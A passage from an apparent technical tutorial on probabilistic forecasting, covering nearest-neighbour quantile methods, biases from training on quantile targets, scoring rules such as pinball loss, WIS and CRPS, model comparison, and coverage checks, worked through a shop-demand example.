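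As a simple safeguard, the shop can record the distance to the k-th neighbour at every origin. If today's distance is larger than almost all past ones, the shop should not trust the quantiles and could instead use a wider interval from its full list of past errors.

### Coverage of the uncorrected quantiles

Neighbour quantiles can be badly calibrated even under a strict rule against using unfinished futures. Zhang and Su tested the version of KReF with random features on four datasets at horizons of 96 and 720 steps. Before any correction, coverage differed from its target by an average of 16 percentage points for 90% intervals, 17 for 80% intervals and 13 for 50% intervals. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so coverage of the 90% intervals must have been far too low in at least some cases. KReF's second stage, which corrects the quantiles using past errors, reduced the average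 gap at 90% to 1 point.

The method clearly failed on exchange rates. At leads from 541 to 720 steps, the uncorrected 90% intervals contained only 67% of outcomes, and almost all the misses fell below the interval. The intervals were therefore mostly too high, since intervals that were only too narrow would have missed on both sides. The test period was only about twice as long as the horizon, so a single long decline with no close match in the archive could explain most of the misses.

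Several of the problems above could have contributed across all the datasets. The squared error used to choose k and θ does not reward a correct spread, and overlapping windows make a set of neighbours look more informative than it is. Zhang and Su do not separate these causes. Similar recent values also do not guarantee similar futures, especially hundreds of steps ahead.

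## Training a model on neighbour quantiles

Direct nearest-neighbour forecasting searches the archive every time the shop needs a forecast. The shop can instead run the search once for each past day and train a model to reproduce the resulting quantiles. The training target for each past day is then an empirical quantile of what followed similar situations, instead of the single outcome the shop recorded. González Ordiano, Gröll and colleagues (2019) call this procedure the nearest neighbours quantile filter in *Probabilistic Energy Forecasting using Quantile Regressions based on a new Nearest Neighbors Quantile Filter*.

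### How the filter works

An ordinary training set has one row per past forecast origin, with the features known at the time and the outcome that followed. The filter keeps the features and changes the outcomes:

1. For each row, find the k rows with the most similar features.
2. Sort the outcomes of those k rows and compute their empirical τ-quantile.
3. Replace the row's own outcome with that quantile.
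4. Fit any regression model to the changed rows, for example by least squares.

The search in step 1 takes most of the time, but its results can be reused for every quantile level. The shop would repeat the other steps for each of its three levels and seven leads, which gives 21 targets per row.

For example, the nine neighbours of one past Monday evening had lead-3 demand of 84, 90, 96, 100, 102, 106, 112, 118 and 130, the same list as before. The filter replaces the demand that followed that evening, whatever its value, with 86.4 for the 10% model, 102 for the median and 125.2 for the 90% model. It assigns probability (j − ½)/k to the j-th of k sorted values and interpolates between them. With nine neighbours, the 90% target is well below the 130 that the (n + 1)τ rule gives, but the two rules nearly agree for the 50 to 200 neighbours that González Ordiano and colleagues used.

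Least squares estimates a mean, so a model trained with it on 90% quantile targets estimates the average target for days with the same features. This average is close to the true quantile if the targets are accurate.

In *New Data-Driven Probabilistic Forecasting Methods with Applications in Energy Systems* (2019), González Ordiano illustrates this by forecasting simulated electricity use 24 hours ahead from the current value alone. With 50 neighbours per row, the 10% and 90% targets appeared to follow a curve, so for each quantile level he fitted a neural network with six hidden neurons instead of a straight line.

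The targets for a single row are always in order because they come from one sorted list, but forecasts from models fitted separately to each level can still cross. González Ordiano and colleagues therefore raise any forecast quantile that is below the previous one to the previous one's value. For example, if the forecast quantiles for a day are 85, 105 and 96, they become 85, 105 and 105.

### What the filter gains and assumes

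The filter was originally used because pinball loss has a kink at zero error, which can cause trouble for gradient-based training, and because standard regression packages minimised other losses. Large forecasting models such as Toto 2.0 now train on pinball loss directly, so these reasons are much weaker.

A second advantage is that forecasting no longer requires a search or a stored archive. The shop puts Monday's features into the fitted model. In the solar power test described below, producing a month of forecasts took 97 seconds with direct neighbour quantiles and between 62 and 69 seconds with filter-trained models. That saving is modest, but it grows with the archive, because a larger archive slows a direct search without slowing a fitted model.

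Quantile targets also limit the harm from memorising. A network that memorises them predicts the neighbours' quantiles, which at least have a realistic spread, instead of intervals with no width.

Unlike direct search, the trained model does not use new records until the shop rebuilds the targets and refits it. It also produces quantiles for a situation unlike any in the archive, without the warning that a large distance to the k-th neighbour would give in direct search.

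The main assumption is that every row has enough close neighbours for their outcomes to represent the distribution of demand given that row's features. *Nearest-Neighbor Based Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasting with Applications in Photovoltaic Systems* (González Ordiano, Doneit and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the method. They note that daily cycles help because similar situations recur, and they select four features before the search because neighbours become sparse when there are many features. The 2019 version can ignore neighbours beyond a maximum distance, which leaves some rows with fewer neighbours, but the solar test did not use this option.

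### The solar power test

González Ordiano and colleagues tested the filter on data from the solar track of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition. The task was to forecast hourly output at three solar plants for 12 successive months, at 99 quantile levels from 1% to 99%. The models' only inputs were weather forecasts of radiation. The table gives the average pinball loss as a percentage of the normalised power scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Each range covers the different numbers of neighbours and, for polynomials, degrees from one to four.

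| Method | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|
| Competition winner | 1.21% |
| Network with ten hidden neurons, quantile targets | 1.51–1.59% |
| Network with six hidden neurons, quantile targets | 1.55–1.61% |
| Polynomials, pinball loss on outcomes | 1.76–1.81% |
| Direct neighbour quantiles | 1.81–1.99% |
| Polynomials, quantile targets | 1.90–1.94% |

Only the polynomials allow a like-for-like comparison of the two ways of training. Even with the best number of neighbours, training on quantile targets gave a loss 5% to 9% higher than training on pinball loss, depending on the polynomial's degree. But on the largest dataset, training took about 121 to 135 seconds with quantile targets, compared with 229 to 272 seconds with pinball loss.

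The networks did better than the polynomials, but they weren't compared with a network trained on pinball loss, so their advantage may come entirely from their flexibility. González Ordiano and colleagues describe the networks' accuracy as similar to the winner's because the losses differ by less than one percentage point, but the best network's loss was 25% higher in relative terms. The winner used an estimated 30 times as much computing, assuming every processor core was fully busy.

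More surprisingly, the best network also beat direct neighbour quantiles, at 1.51% against 1.81%, even though it was trained on neighbour quantiles. This is likely because each target is a noisy estimate from 50 outcomes, and a small network cannot fit all of that noise, so it averages errors across many rows.

The filter-trained models' calibration was less convincing. From November to February, which is summer at the plants, far too many outcomes fell below their quantiles. González Ordiano and colleagues suggest that the weather forecasts overestimated sunshine in those months. With those months excluded, the ten-neuron network's coverage was close to the stated levels, but this removes a third of the test period based on the results, which a forecaster could not have done in advance. Over the full 12 months, direct neighbour quantiles had the best coverage despite their higher pinball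 loss.

*Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) uses the filter as a benchmark and compares it with neural networks trained on pinball loss. On four datasets, covering electricity use, bicycle rentals, power-system data and electricity prices, the filter's CRPS was 8% to 20% higher, though it trained much faster. The network designs also differed, since the pinball-loss method used a separate network for each quantile level, whereas the filter used one network for all levels. The published version, *Generating probabilistic forecasts from arbitrary point forecasts* (Phipps and colleagues, 2024), keeps the filter as a benchmark but uses partly different data.

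In the 2023 comparison, the filter's 98% intervals were about as wide as those from pinball training, but its 40% intervals were between a third and 60% wider. Neighbourhoods that mix different situations could produce this pattern, because they spread out the middle of the distribution while the largest neighbour outcome still limits the extremes.

### Choosing a loss for quantile targets

A forecaster can fit quantile targets with squared error, absolute error or pinball loss. It can also train without these targets, by pairing each row's features with every neighbour's raw outcome and minimising pinball loss over all the pairs.

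Training on quantile targets with pinball loss applies the quantile level twice. Minimizing pinball loss at the 90% level gives the 90% quantile of the targets. If the targets are already estimates of a 90% quantile, the result is a value that 90% of those estimates fall below.

Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the correct 90% quantile is 0.90. Each row has its own independent list of 19 outcomes, and its 90% target is the 18th smallest. Over many rows these targets average 18/20 = 0.90, but they vary from row to row with a standard deviation of 0.065. A target is at or below x when at least 18 of the 19 outcomes are, which has probability

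19x¹⁸(1 − x) + x¹⁹.

This reaches 0.9 when x is about 0.97. A model trained with pinball loss therefore learns a nominal 90% quantile that lies above about 97% of outcomes. The nominal 10% quantile is too low by the same amount, so the nominal 80% interval covers about 94% of outcomes.

The table compares the four choices for this example and for normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, again with 19 outcomes per row and a very large number of rows.

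| Training loss | 90% quantile, even spread | 90% quantile, normal demand | Coverage, normal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on targets | 0.900 | 127.6 | 91.6% |
| Absolute error on targets | 0.913 | 127.2 | 91.3% |
| Pinball loss on targets | 0.972 | 138.1 | 97.2% |
| Pinball loss on raw outcomes | 0.900 | 125.6 | 90.0% |

Squared and absolute error are slightly off for normal demand because the targets have a skewed distribution, and this error shrinks quickly as the lists get longer. The bias from pinball loss on targets shrinks more slowly. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, derive an approximation for long lists:

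bias ≈ z · (standard error of the empirical quantile),

where z is the τ-quantile of a standard normal distribution. For 100 neighbours and the same normal demand, the standard error at the 90% level is 3.4 units, so the forecast is about 4.4 units too high and covers 93% of outcomes. At the median, z is zero and the bias disappears.

These figures assume that each row has an independent list. In the filter, rows with similar features share most of their neighbours and so have similar targets. A very flexible model can follow the targets closely, including their errors, and would then give much the same forecast with any of the three losses on targets. The bias appears when a model smooths across rows whose lists differ, as a polynomial must.

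Training with pinball loss on the neighbours' raw outcomes avoids the bias entirely, but it is less convenient than the filter because it needs software that minimises pinball loss and turns 1,000 rows with 100 neighbours each into 100,000 training pairs. A forecaster who has such software could instead train on each row's own outcome. Adding the neighbours' outcomes would then help only by smoothing the data and discouraging memorising, and it would mix in less similar days.

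### When targets differ for real reasons

The example treats all variation between targets as estimation error. In practice, the targets may also differ because of something the features do not capture. In that case, averaging the targets makes the intervals too narrow.

Suppose two flats have identical descriptions, but one always rents for $100 a night and the other for $200. Every quantile target is then $100 for the first flat and $200 for the second. A model trained on these targets with squared error predicts $150 at every quantile level, so its interval has zero width and contains neither price. A model trained with pinball loss predicts a 10% quantile of $100 and a 90% quantile of $200, which are the correct quantiles given only the description. Pinball loss gives the same result if the model is trained on the raw prices instead of the targets.

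Zhu and colleagues trained language models to predict distributions from text. One task was to predict an Airbnb listing's prices from its description, and another was to predict how long a question on the programming site Stack Overflow would wait for answers. Neither task is time series forecasting. For Airbnb, they collected each listing's price in at least four monthly snapshots and turned these prices into targets at 99 quantile levels. They then compared losses using the same language model, which also received eight similar listings as input.

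| Training loss | Average error against the targets | CRPS skill (higher is better) | Width of 95% interval, as a share of median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error on targets | 26.55% | 0.468 | 3.6% |
| Squared error on targets | 26.64% | 0.474 | 4.2% |
| Pinball loss on targets | 32.66% | 0.533 | 151% |
| Pinball loss on each listing's median | 32.80% | 0.533 | 152% |

Zhu and colleagues recommend training with absolute error, which gave the lowest error against the targets and the narrowest intervals. They attribute the wide intervals from applying pinball loss to the targets to the bias derived above. They also give little weight to pinball loss's better CRPS skill, because CRPS averages pinball losses over all quantile levels, so pinball training optimises it directly.

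The bias is real, but it cannot plausibly explain intervals 40 times as wide, because estimation error in a listing's quantiles is limited by how much that listing's own prices vary. The last row of the table also points to another cause. According to Zhu and colleagues' theory, training on the median alone makes all the quantiles converge on the median as listings gain more observations, which would give narrow intervals. Instead, it gave the widest ones. Prices apparently differ far more between listings with similar descriptions than from month to month within one listing, as with the two flats.

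The narrow intervals look badly overconfident. The forecasts miss by 27% on average, but the intervals span only 3.6% of the median price, so they probably fail to contain most actual prices. Zhu and colleagues don't report coverage figures, which would settle this. But CRPS is a proper score, meaning its expected value is best when the forecast matches the true distribution, so needlessly wide intervals should have made the skill worse.

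Neighbour targets are less exposed to this problem than targets built from repeated observations of one item. If the shop's features omit a nearby festival, a good set of neighbours includes both festival days and ordinary days, so the difference between them widens the spread of outcomes in every list. The problem returns when all of a row's neighbours come from the same episode. Rows from festival weeks then have high targets and rows from ordinary weeks have low ones, and a least-squares fit predicts values between the two.

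### Errors that targets pass on to the model

Even with a suitable loss, a model can only be as good as its targets. In the earlier example of a shop with 1,000 days of records spread evenly from 0 to 30 degrees, using 499 neighbours makes the 90% target for a 15-degree day 8.7 units too high. At the ends of the range, the neighbours are also all on one side. Every day warmer than 22.5 degrees has the same neighbours, the warmest half of the records, and so the same target of about 164. For a 30-degree day, the correct target is 186, and 164 would cover only 59% of outcomes.

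More training or a more flexible model would not help, because it would reproduce these targets more closely. A straight line would do better at 30 degrees, giving about 176, because it cannot bend to follow the flat ends. This may be why extra neighbours did not hurt the polynomials in the solar test. Going from 50 to 200 neighbours raised the ten-neuron network's loss from 1.51% to 1.59% and the direct method's from 1.81% to 1.99%, while the polynomials' losses fell slightly.

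Targets in the tails are noisy, and shared neighbours spread that noise across rows. On average, each outcome appears in the lists of k rows. With 50 neighbours, the filter's 99% target is the largest value in the list. If a data entry error once recorded demand as 400, about 50 rows would have a 99% target of 400. Under squared error, those rows would strongly influence the fit. Absolute error limits their influence only if they are a minority among similar rows, and here they would mostly be neighbours of one another. Zhu and colleagues suggest weighting each target by the inverse of its variance, so that tail targets from short lists get less weight, but they leave testing this to later work.

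Sharing also makes the training set look more informative than it is. In the temperature example with 99 neighbours, two days with adjacent temperatures share about 98 of them. The 1,000 targets change smoothly and a model can fit them closely, but they contain roughly as much independent information as ten non-overlapping lists of neighbours. Regression software usually treats rows as independent, so its standard errors would be far too small.

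### Testing on realised outcomes

Comparing the forecasts with the constructed targets reveals none of these errors. A model that reproduced the 499-neighbour targets exactly would have zero error on that test, but its 90% quantile would cover 96% of realised demand values on 15-degree days and 59% on 30-degree days. The choice of test can also change how losses rank, as in the Airbnb results, where absolute error ranks ahead of pinball loss on error against the targets but behind it on CRPS skill.

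The shop should therefore keep the raw outcomes for its test period and score every forecast against them, as González Ordiano and colleagues did for the solar plants. It also has to split the records by date before running the filter, because otherwise demand from the test period enters the training targets. Holding out rows at random causes the same problem, since a held-out row shares most of its neighbours with training rows.

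A training row may have neighbours from later dates in the training period, provided their outcomes were known before the first test forecast. This rule is looser than the one for a direct search at each past origin because the model is fitted only once, at the end of the training period. To choose the number of neighbours, k, the shop can set aside the last few months before the test period, build targets from the earlier records for several values of k, and keep the value with the lowest pinball loss on actual demand in the months set aside.

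## Scoring quantile forecasts

Suppose demand on Thursday had been 140 units instead of 112. The shop's quantiles of 80, 100 and 130 would all have been too low, with pinball losses of 0.1 × 60 = 6 at the 10% level, 0.5 × 40 = 20 at the median and 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the 90% level.

The interval score grades both ends of a prediction interval together. For a central interval that should miss a share α of outcomes, it equals

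width + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if the outcome is outside).

The shop's 80% interval has α = 0.2 and a width of 50. Demand of 140 is 10 units above the upper end, so the penalty is (2/α) × 10 = 100, and adding the width gives an interval score of 150. The two outer pinball losses are 6 and 9, and the score is 2/α = 10 times their sum. This relation holds for any outcome, so the interval score, like pinball loss, is lowest on average when the forecaster issues the correct quantiles.

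### From three losses to one score

The weighted interval score combines the median m with any number of central intervals. With K intervals and an outcome y, Bracher and colleagues define it as

WIS = (½ · |y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) · IS_k) / (K + ½),

where IS_k is the score of the k-th interval. The shop has one interval, so its score is (20 + 0.1 × 150)/1.5 = 23.3. Twice the average of the three pinball losses, 2 × 35/3, gives the same number.

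Doubling the average puts the score on the same scale as an absolute error. If the shop had forecast 100 at every level, its losses would have been 4, 20 and 36, and its score would have been 40, equal to its absolute error. The shop can therefore compare a point forecast directly with a quantile forecast.

The score splits into spread, which comes from the interval widths, and penalties for overprediction and underprediction. The median's error counts towards the penalties. The table shows the split for three possible values of Thursday's demand.

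| Demand | Pinball losses at 10%, 50%, 90% | WIS | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9, 15, 6 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 112 | 3.2, 6, 1.8 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 140 | 6, 20, 9 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 20.0 |

A large underprediction term and a small overprediction term, both averaged over many days, suggest that the forecasts are too low. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes free software that computes and plots both terms and the spread term, which it calls "dispersion".

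With more and more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, the CRPS of earlier sections:

CRPS = ∫₀¹ 2 · (pinball loss at level τ) dτ.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx, the squared gap between the forecast distribution function F and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome y, integrated over all x.

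Weighted quantile loss does not depend on the units of the data. It is twice the total pinball loss divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes. Some definitions average the loss over the quantile levels, while Adler and colleagues sum it, which changes the number but not the ranking of models. For the three outcomes in the table, the scores total 50.7 and demand totals 322, so the averaged version is 0.157, or about 16% of demand. Many foundation models output only quantiles, so researchers often use this loss in place of CRPS.

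### What a coarse grid leaves out

The approximation to CRPS depends on the quantile levels. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20 and the forecaster issues the true quantiles. The table gives the expected score on different grids of levels.

| Quantile levels | Expected score of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 10.0 |
| 10%, 20%, … 90% | 12.3 |
| The 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub | 10.1 |
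| All levels (CRPS) | 11.3 |

Pinball losses are largest near the median, so a grid with most of its levels in the middle gives a higher (worse) score. A model scored on nine levels may therefore look worse than one scored on 23 even if the two are equally good. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* uses the same nine levels for all 14 models, which avoids a similar problem in measuring calibration.

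A score computed on a grid also doesn't measure how well a forecaster predicts the tails beyond the outermost levels. Suppose two forecasters both issue 80, 100 and 130 for the shop's three levels, but one believes the 99% quantile is 135 and the other believes it is 200. Their scores on those three levels are identical whatever the demand. If the grid included the 99% level and demand came to 180, the first would have a loss of 44.6 at that level and the second a loss of 0.2.

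Four of the Forecast Hub's 23 quantile levels are below 5% or above 95%. These two ranges cover 10% of the scale from 0 to 100% but get 17% of the weight, so the Hub's score emphasises the tails slightly more than CRPS does. With forecasts for 50 states, about one outcome a week would fall outside even a perfect model's 98% intervals, and the submitted quantiles do not show how much probability the model gave to such an outcome. Bracher and colleagues therefore advise against using quantiles to approximate the logarithmic score, which depends on that probability.

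### Averaging across series and leads

An average of raw scores depends mostly on the series with the largest numbers. If a shop tests two models on a snack that sells 1,000 units a day and a gadget that sells 10, each model's average will depend mostly on its snack forecasts.

| | Score on the snack | Score on the gadget | Average score | Average after dividing by mean demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
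| Model A | 100 | 4 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 105 | 2 | 53.5 | 0.15 |

Model A wins on the raw average because it is 5 units better on the snack, but Model B wins after scaling because it halves the score on the gadget. With weighted quantile loss, the ranking depends on how the shop combines the products. If it pools both products before dividing, A wins with a loss of 0.103 to B's 0.106, but if it computes the loss for each product and then averages, B wins.

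The right choice depends on the consequences of errors. Bracher and colleagues defend unscaled scores for epidemics on the grounds that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The same argument supports raw scores for the shop if a missing unit of either product costs about the same. If a missing gadget costs a hundred times as much as a missing snack, the shop should weight the scores by those costs. Equal weight for every series makes more sense in a benchmark whose series have different units, such as degrees and dollars, because their raw scores can't be meaningfully added.

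Scaling can let a product that sold almost nothing during the test dominate the overall score, because its denominator is near zero. Another common denominator is the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. The mean scaled interval score uses it, as does the mean absolute scaled error for point forecasts. On glucose readings, Adler and colleagues found scaled errors of 5.8 to 7.3 for all seven of their models. The models forecast up to 64 steps ahead, but the denominator measured changes over a single step, so errors this large don't necessarily mean the forecasts were bad.

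Dividing each day's loss by that day's demand is worse, because it changes which forecast is best. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. The median is 100, but a forecast of 100 has an average percentage error of 44%, while a forecast of 50 has one of 39%. A forecaster graded this way would get the best score by reporting 50 as the median. Using the same denominator for every day in a series avoids this, and fixing it before the test period starts keeps the average across series proper too.

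Long leads dominate the average score, just as large series do. In the earlier example where demand changes by a random amount each day, the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast is 5.6 at lead 1 and 14.9 at lead 7, and the last three days of the week contribute 54% of the week's total. A model that is 10% better at lead 1 and 5% worse at lead 7 therefore has a worse average, even though it is better for a shop that reorders every morning and only needs lead 1. Bracher and colleagues suggest looking at each lead separately, especially for cumulative totals, where errors build up.

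Weighting also affects coverage figures. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a foundation model, reports coverage on 97 forecasting tasks. Coverage pooled over all forecast steps was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at each of eleven levels. Coverage averaged over datasets was 0.4 to 2.5 points too low at every level from 20% upwards. The predicted quantiles were too low on datasets with few forecast steps, which have little weight in the pooled figure.

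### Comparing two models

Forecasters usually report a score relative to a baseline. The skill score is 1 − (model's score / baseline's score), which is positive when the model is better. The arithmetic mean of these ratios over several series can mislead. If a model's score is half the baseline's on one series and double on another, the mean ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the model is worse. Swapping the model and the baseline also gives 1.25. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

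To judge whether a difference in scores could be chance, the shop should compare the model and the baseline day by day, because both do badly on the same surprising days. Suppose it has 100 forecasts from each, with an average score of 10 for the model and 11 for the baseline, and a standard deviation of 8 for both. If their scores have a correlation of 0.95, the daily differences have a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.25, and the gap of 1 is about four times that. Treating the scores as two separate samples would give a standard error of 1.13, and the same gap would look like noise.

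This is the idea of the Diebold–Mariano test, which also allows for dependence between successive differences. At lead 3, some of the same unexpected events affect forecasts issued on neighbouring evenings. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5, and differences two days apart have one of 0.25, the variance of the average is about 2.5 times as large as it would be if the differences were independent. The standard error rises to 0.40, so the gap is still 2.5 standard errors, but the evidence is much weaker than it first appeared.

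The pairs have to match exactly. A model that issued no forecasts in holiday weeks would otherwise gain from having skipped the hardest days.

Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension to many series or leads at once. A holiday that causes a large forecast error for one product probably causes large errors for all 50, so 50 products over 100 days do not amount to 5,000 independent comparisons. A cautious solution is to average the differences over all products for each forecast origin, using the shop's chosen weights, and then test the 100 daily averages.

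### A good score does not certify calibration

In expectation, no forecast can score better than the true distribution under a proper score. But when two imperfect forecasts are compared, the one with the lower score isn't necessarily better calibrated, because its advantage may come from better information about which days will be busy.

Adler and colleagues used glucose readings from 16 people to compare five foundation models with a neural network called N-BEATS and with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts from a series' past values and errors. Of the seven models, ARIMA had the best weighted quantile loss, just ahead of the foundation model TiRex, but the worst calibration.

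| | ARIMA | TiRex |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted quantile loss | 56.26 | 56.56 |
| Average gap between stated and observed probabilities | 14.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Average coverage above the nominal level, four central intervals | 28.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Scaled interval width | 1.97 | 0.91 |
| Scaled error of the median | 5.96 | 5.84 |

Adler and colleagues warn against using weighted quantile loss to choose the best-calibrated model, and in their results it would have led to the wrong choice. They also argue that such scores are biased towards sharpness, but this example does not show that, since ARIMA's intervals were much wider.

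ARIMA's good score is surprising because, for normal distributions, intervals twice as wide as they should be raise the expected CRPS by 16%, and TiRex also had a slightly better median. The measures scale each person's readings differently, so a few people may have counted for more in one measure than in another. A 0.5% lead with 16 people could also be due to chance. But the daily crime data in the same study show a similar pattern with a larger margin. N-BEATS had the lowest weighted quantile loss there, 37.8 against 39.3 for the next best model, but its calibration gap was 10.3 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 for the foundation models.

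Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead influenza forecasts for the 2016–17 season. A kernel density model had a weighted interval score of 0.25 percentage points, better than the 0.35 of a seasonal ARIMA model. The intervals were about equally wide on average, so the kernel model's advantage came from smaller penalties. But the kernel model was further from its stated coverage, because its 80% intervals contained every outcome, while those of the ARIMA model contained 88%.

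Overconfident forecasts can also get good weighted interval scores. Among 26 models from that season, two had fairly accurate centres but were too sharp, with too little probability in the tails. Their weighted interval scores were comparatively good, but their logarithmic scores were exceptionally poor. For an outcome far outside the forecast, the weighted interval score grows roughly in proportion to the distance, whereas the logarithmic score can grow without limit as the forecast probability of that outcome approaches zero. Bracher and colleagues consider the milder penalty more robust for epidemics, but suggest the logarithmic score where a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

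It therefore makes sense to report coverage next to the score. For forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia, *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the weighted interval score, the same score relative to an ARIMA baseline, and the coverage.

### Splitting the score

The score itself can also reveal how much of a model's loss comes from miscalibration. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, build on earlier work to write the average score as

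score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For a forecast at a single quantile level, the three terms come from three average pinball losses:

- S, the loss of the forecasts as issued.
- S_rc, the loss after recalibration, which replaces each forecast value with the τ-quantile of the outcomes that followed when the model issued that value.
- S_mg, the loss of a constant forecast equal to the τ-quantile of all the outcomes.

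Miscalibration is S − S_rc, the amount the score would improve if the forecasts were relabelled without new information. Discrimination is S_mg − S_rc, which measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones once they are calibrated. Uncertainty is S_mg, which is the same for every model.

Suppose half of a shop's days are quiet, with mean demand of 80, and half are busy, with a mean of 120. Demand is normally distributed around each mean with a standard deviation of 20. The table compares three forecasts of the 90% quantile.

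| Forecast | Quiet days | Busy days | Coverage | Pinball loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 105.6 | 145.6 | 90% | 3.51 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Ten units too low | 95.6 | 135.6 | 78.3% | 4.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| The same every day | 137.0 | 137.0 | 90% | 4.81 | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty is 4.81 for every forecast. Stock set to the second forecast runs out more than twice as often as it should, yet this forecast scores better than the third, which is perfectly calibrated on average. The second forecast's discrimination of 1.30 more than offsets its miscalibration of 0.54. Adding 10 units to each of its values would remove the miscalibration. Gneiting and Resin separate miscalibration that a constant shift can remove from miscalibration that varies with the forecast value.

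With real data, a model rarely issues the same value twice, so estimating S_rc requires smoothing. Gneiting and Resin assume that a higher forecast never has a lower recalibrated value. Their method sorts the outcomes by forecast and starts with each outcome in its own group. Whenever a group's quantile is higher than the next group's, it merges the two and computes the quantile of the combined outcomes, until the quantiles never decrease from one group to the next. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can then be negative. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to CRPS and so to whole distributions.

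Gneiting and Resin applied the split to the Bank of England's quarterly inflation forecasts. For the 75% quantile, miscalibration generally grew with the lead time, and discrimination shrank. At leads of four quarters or more, miscalibration exceeded discrimination, so the forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the constant is the 75% quantile of the test outcomes, which the Bank could not have known in advance.

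The merging method chooses the best recalibration in hindsight, so even a perfect forecast will usually show some miscalibration in a finite sample. Gneiting and Resin argue that the ordering constraint prevents overfitting. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) disagree in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* and instead recalibrate with a straight line, fitted by quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. A line can miss curved patterns of error, but it lets them test whether two models differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. Such a test can find differences that don't show up in the total score. For US inflation, professional forecasters and consumers had similar calibration and no significant difference in overall score, but the professionals' discrimination was significantly better.

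Dimitriadis and Puke also examined one-day-ahead forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on US stock index futures from 2008 to 2022. Banks use this quantile to measure how much they could lose on a bad day.

| Model | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on price movements within each day | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| Based on daily returns (GARCH) | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
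| Quantile of the past 250 days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

The ranking by calibration is the reverse of the ranking by score. The first two models assume normally distributed errors, which probably explains much of their miscalibration, since extreme returns are more common than a normal distribution implies. Their scores do not differ significantly, but both models score significantly better than the third.

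A standard calibration test rejected both of the better models and passed only the quantile of past returns, whose score was 27% worse than the best. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on such tests could push banks towards a method that reacts slowly when a crisis begins. Recalibrating with the fitted lines would favour the first model even more, lowering its score to 3.75 and that of the past-returns method only to 5.04.

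## Checking coverage, calibration and sharpness

A score combines calibration with sharpness and information, so a forecaster has to count outcomes to check whether the stated probabilities are right. If demand was at or below the shop's lead-3 forecast of the 90% quantile on 84 of 100 days, coverage at that level is 84%, which is 6 percentage points too low.

### Coverage at each level

The pattern across quantile levels shows what is wrong with the forecast. Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The table compares the correct forecast with a biased one whose quantiles are all 10 units too low, an overconfident one with half the correct spread, and an underconfident one with twice the correct spread.

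| Forecast | Coverage of 10% quantile | Coverage of 50% quantile | Coverage of 90% quantile | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Biased | 3.7% | 30.9% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Overconfident | 26.1% | 50% | 73.9% | 47.8% |
| Underconfident | 0.5% | 50% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Bias moves coverage in the same direction at every quantile level. Overconfidence moves coverage towards 50%, and underconfidence moves it towards 0% or 100%. Overconfidence and underconfidence don't affect coverage at the median, so checking only the median would miss both problems.

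*Parity Calibration* (Chung and Rumack, 2023) plots 100 stated levels on the horizontal axis against observed coverage on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecast follows the diagonal. The curve for the biased forecast would lie below the diagonal throughout, the curve for the overconfident one would be too flat, and the curve for the underconfident one would be too steep in the middle. Many studies report the average vertical distance from the diagonal as the gap between stated and observed probabilities.

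The shop should count misses below and above an interval separately. In this example, an interval from 59 to 118 contains demand on 80% of days, as an 80% interval should, but demand is above 118 on 18% of days and below 59 on only 2%. A shop that stocked 118 units would run out almost twice as often as the intended 10% of days.

When many outcomes have the same value, a correct τ-quantile can cover more than a share τ of them. A solar plant's output at night is certain to be zero, so every correct quantile is zero and covers 100% of outcomes. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* gives this example and warns that such data inflate coverage errors. A check with two conditions avoids this problem: the share of outcomes strictly below the τ-quantile should be at most τ, and the share at or below it should be at least τ. For a spare part that sells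 nothing on 79% of days, the correct median is 0. Demand is strictly below 0 on 0% of days and at or below 0 on 79%, so the median passes because 50% lies between the two. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) applies the same two conditions within groups of forecasts that share a predicted quantile.

### The histogram of probability integral transforms

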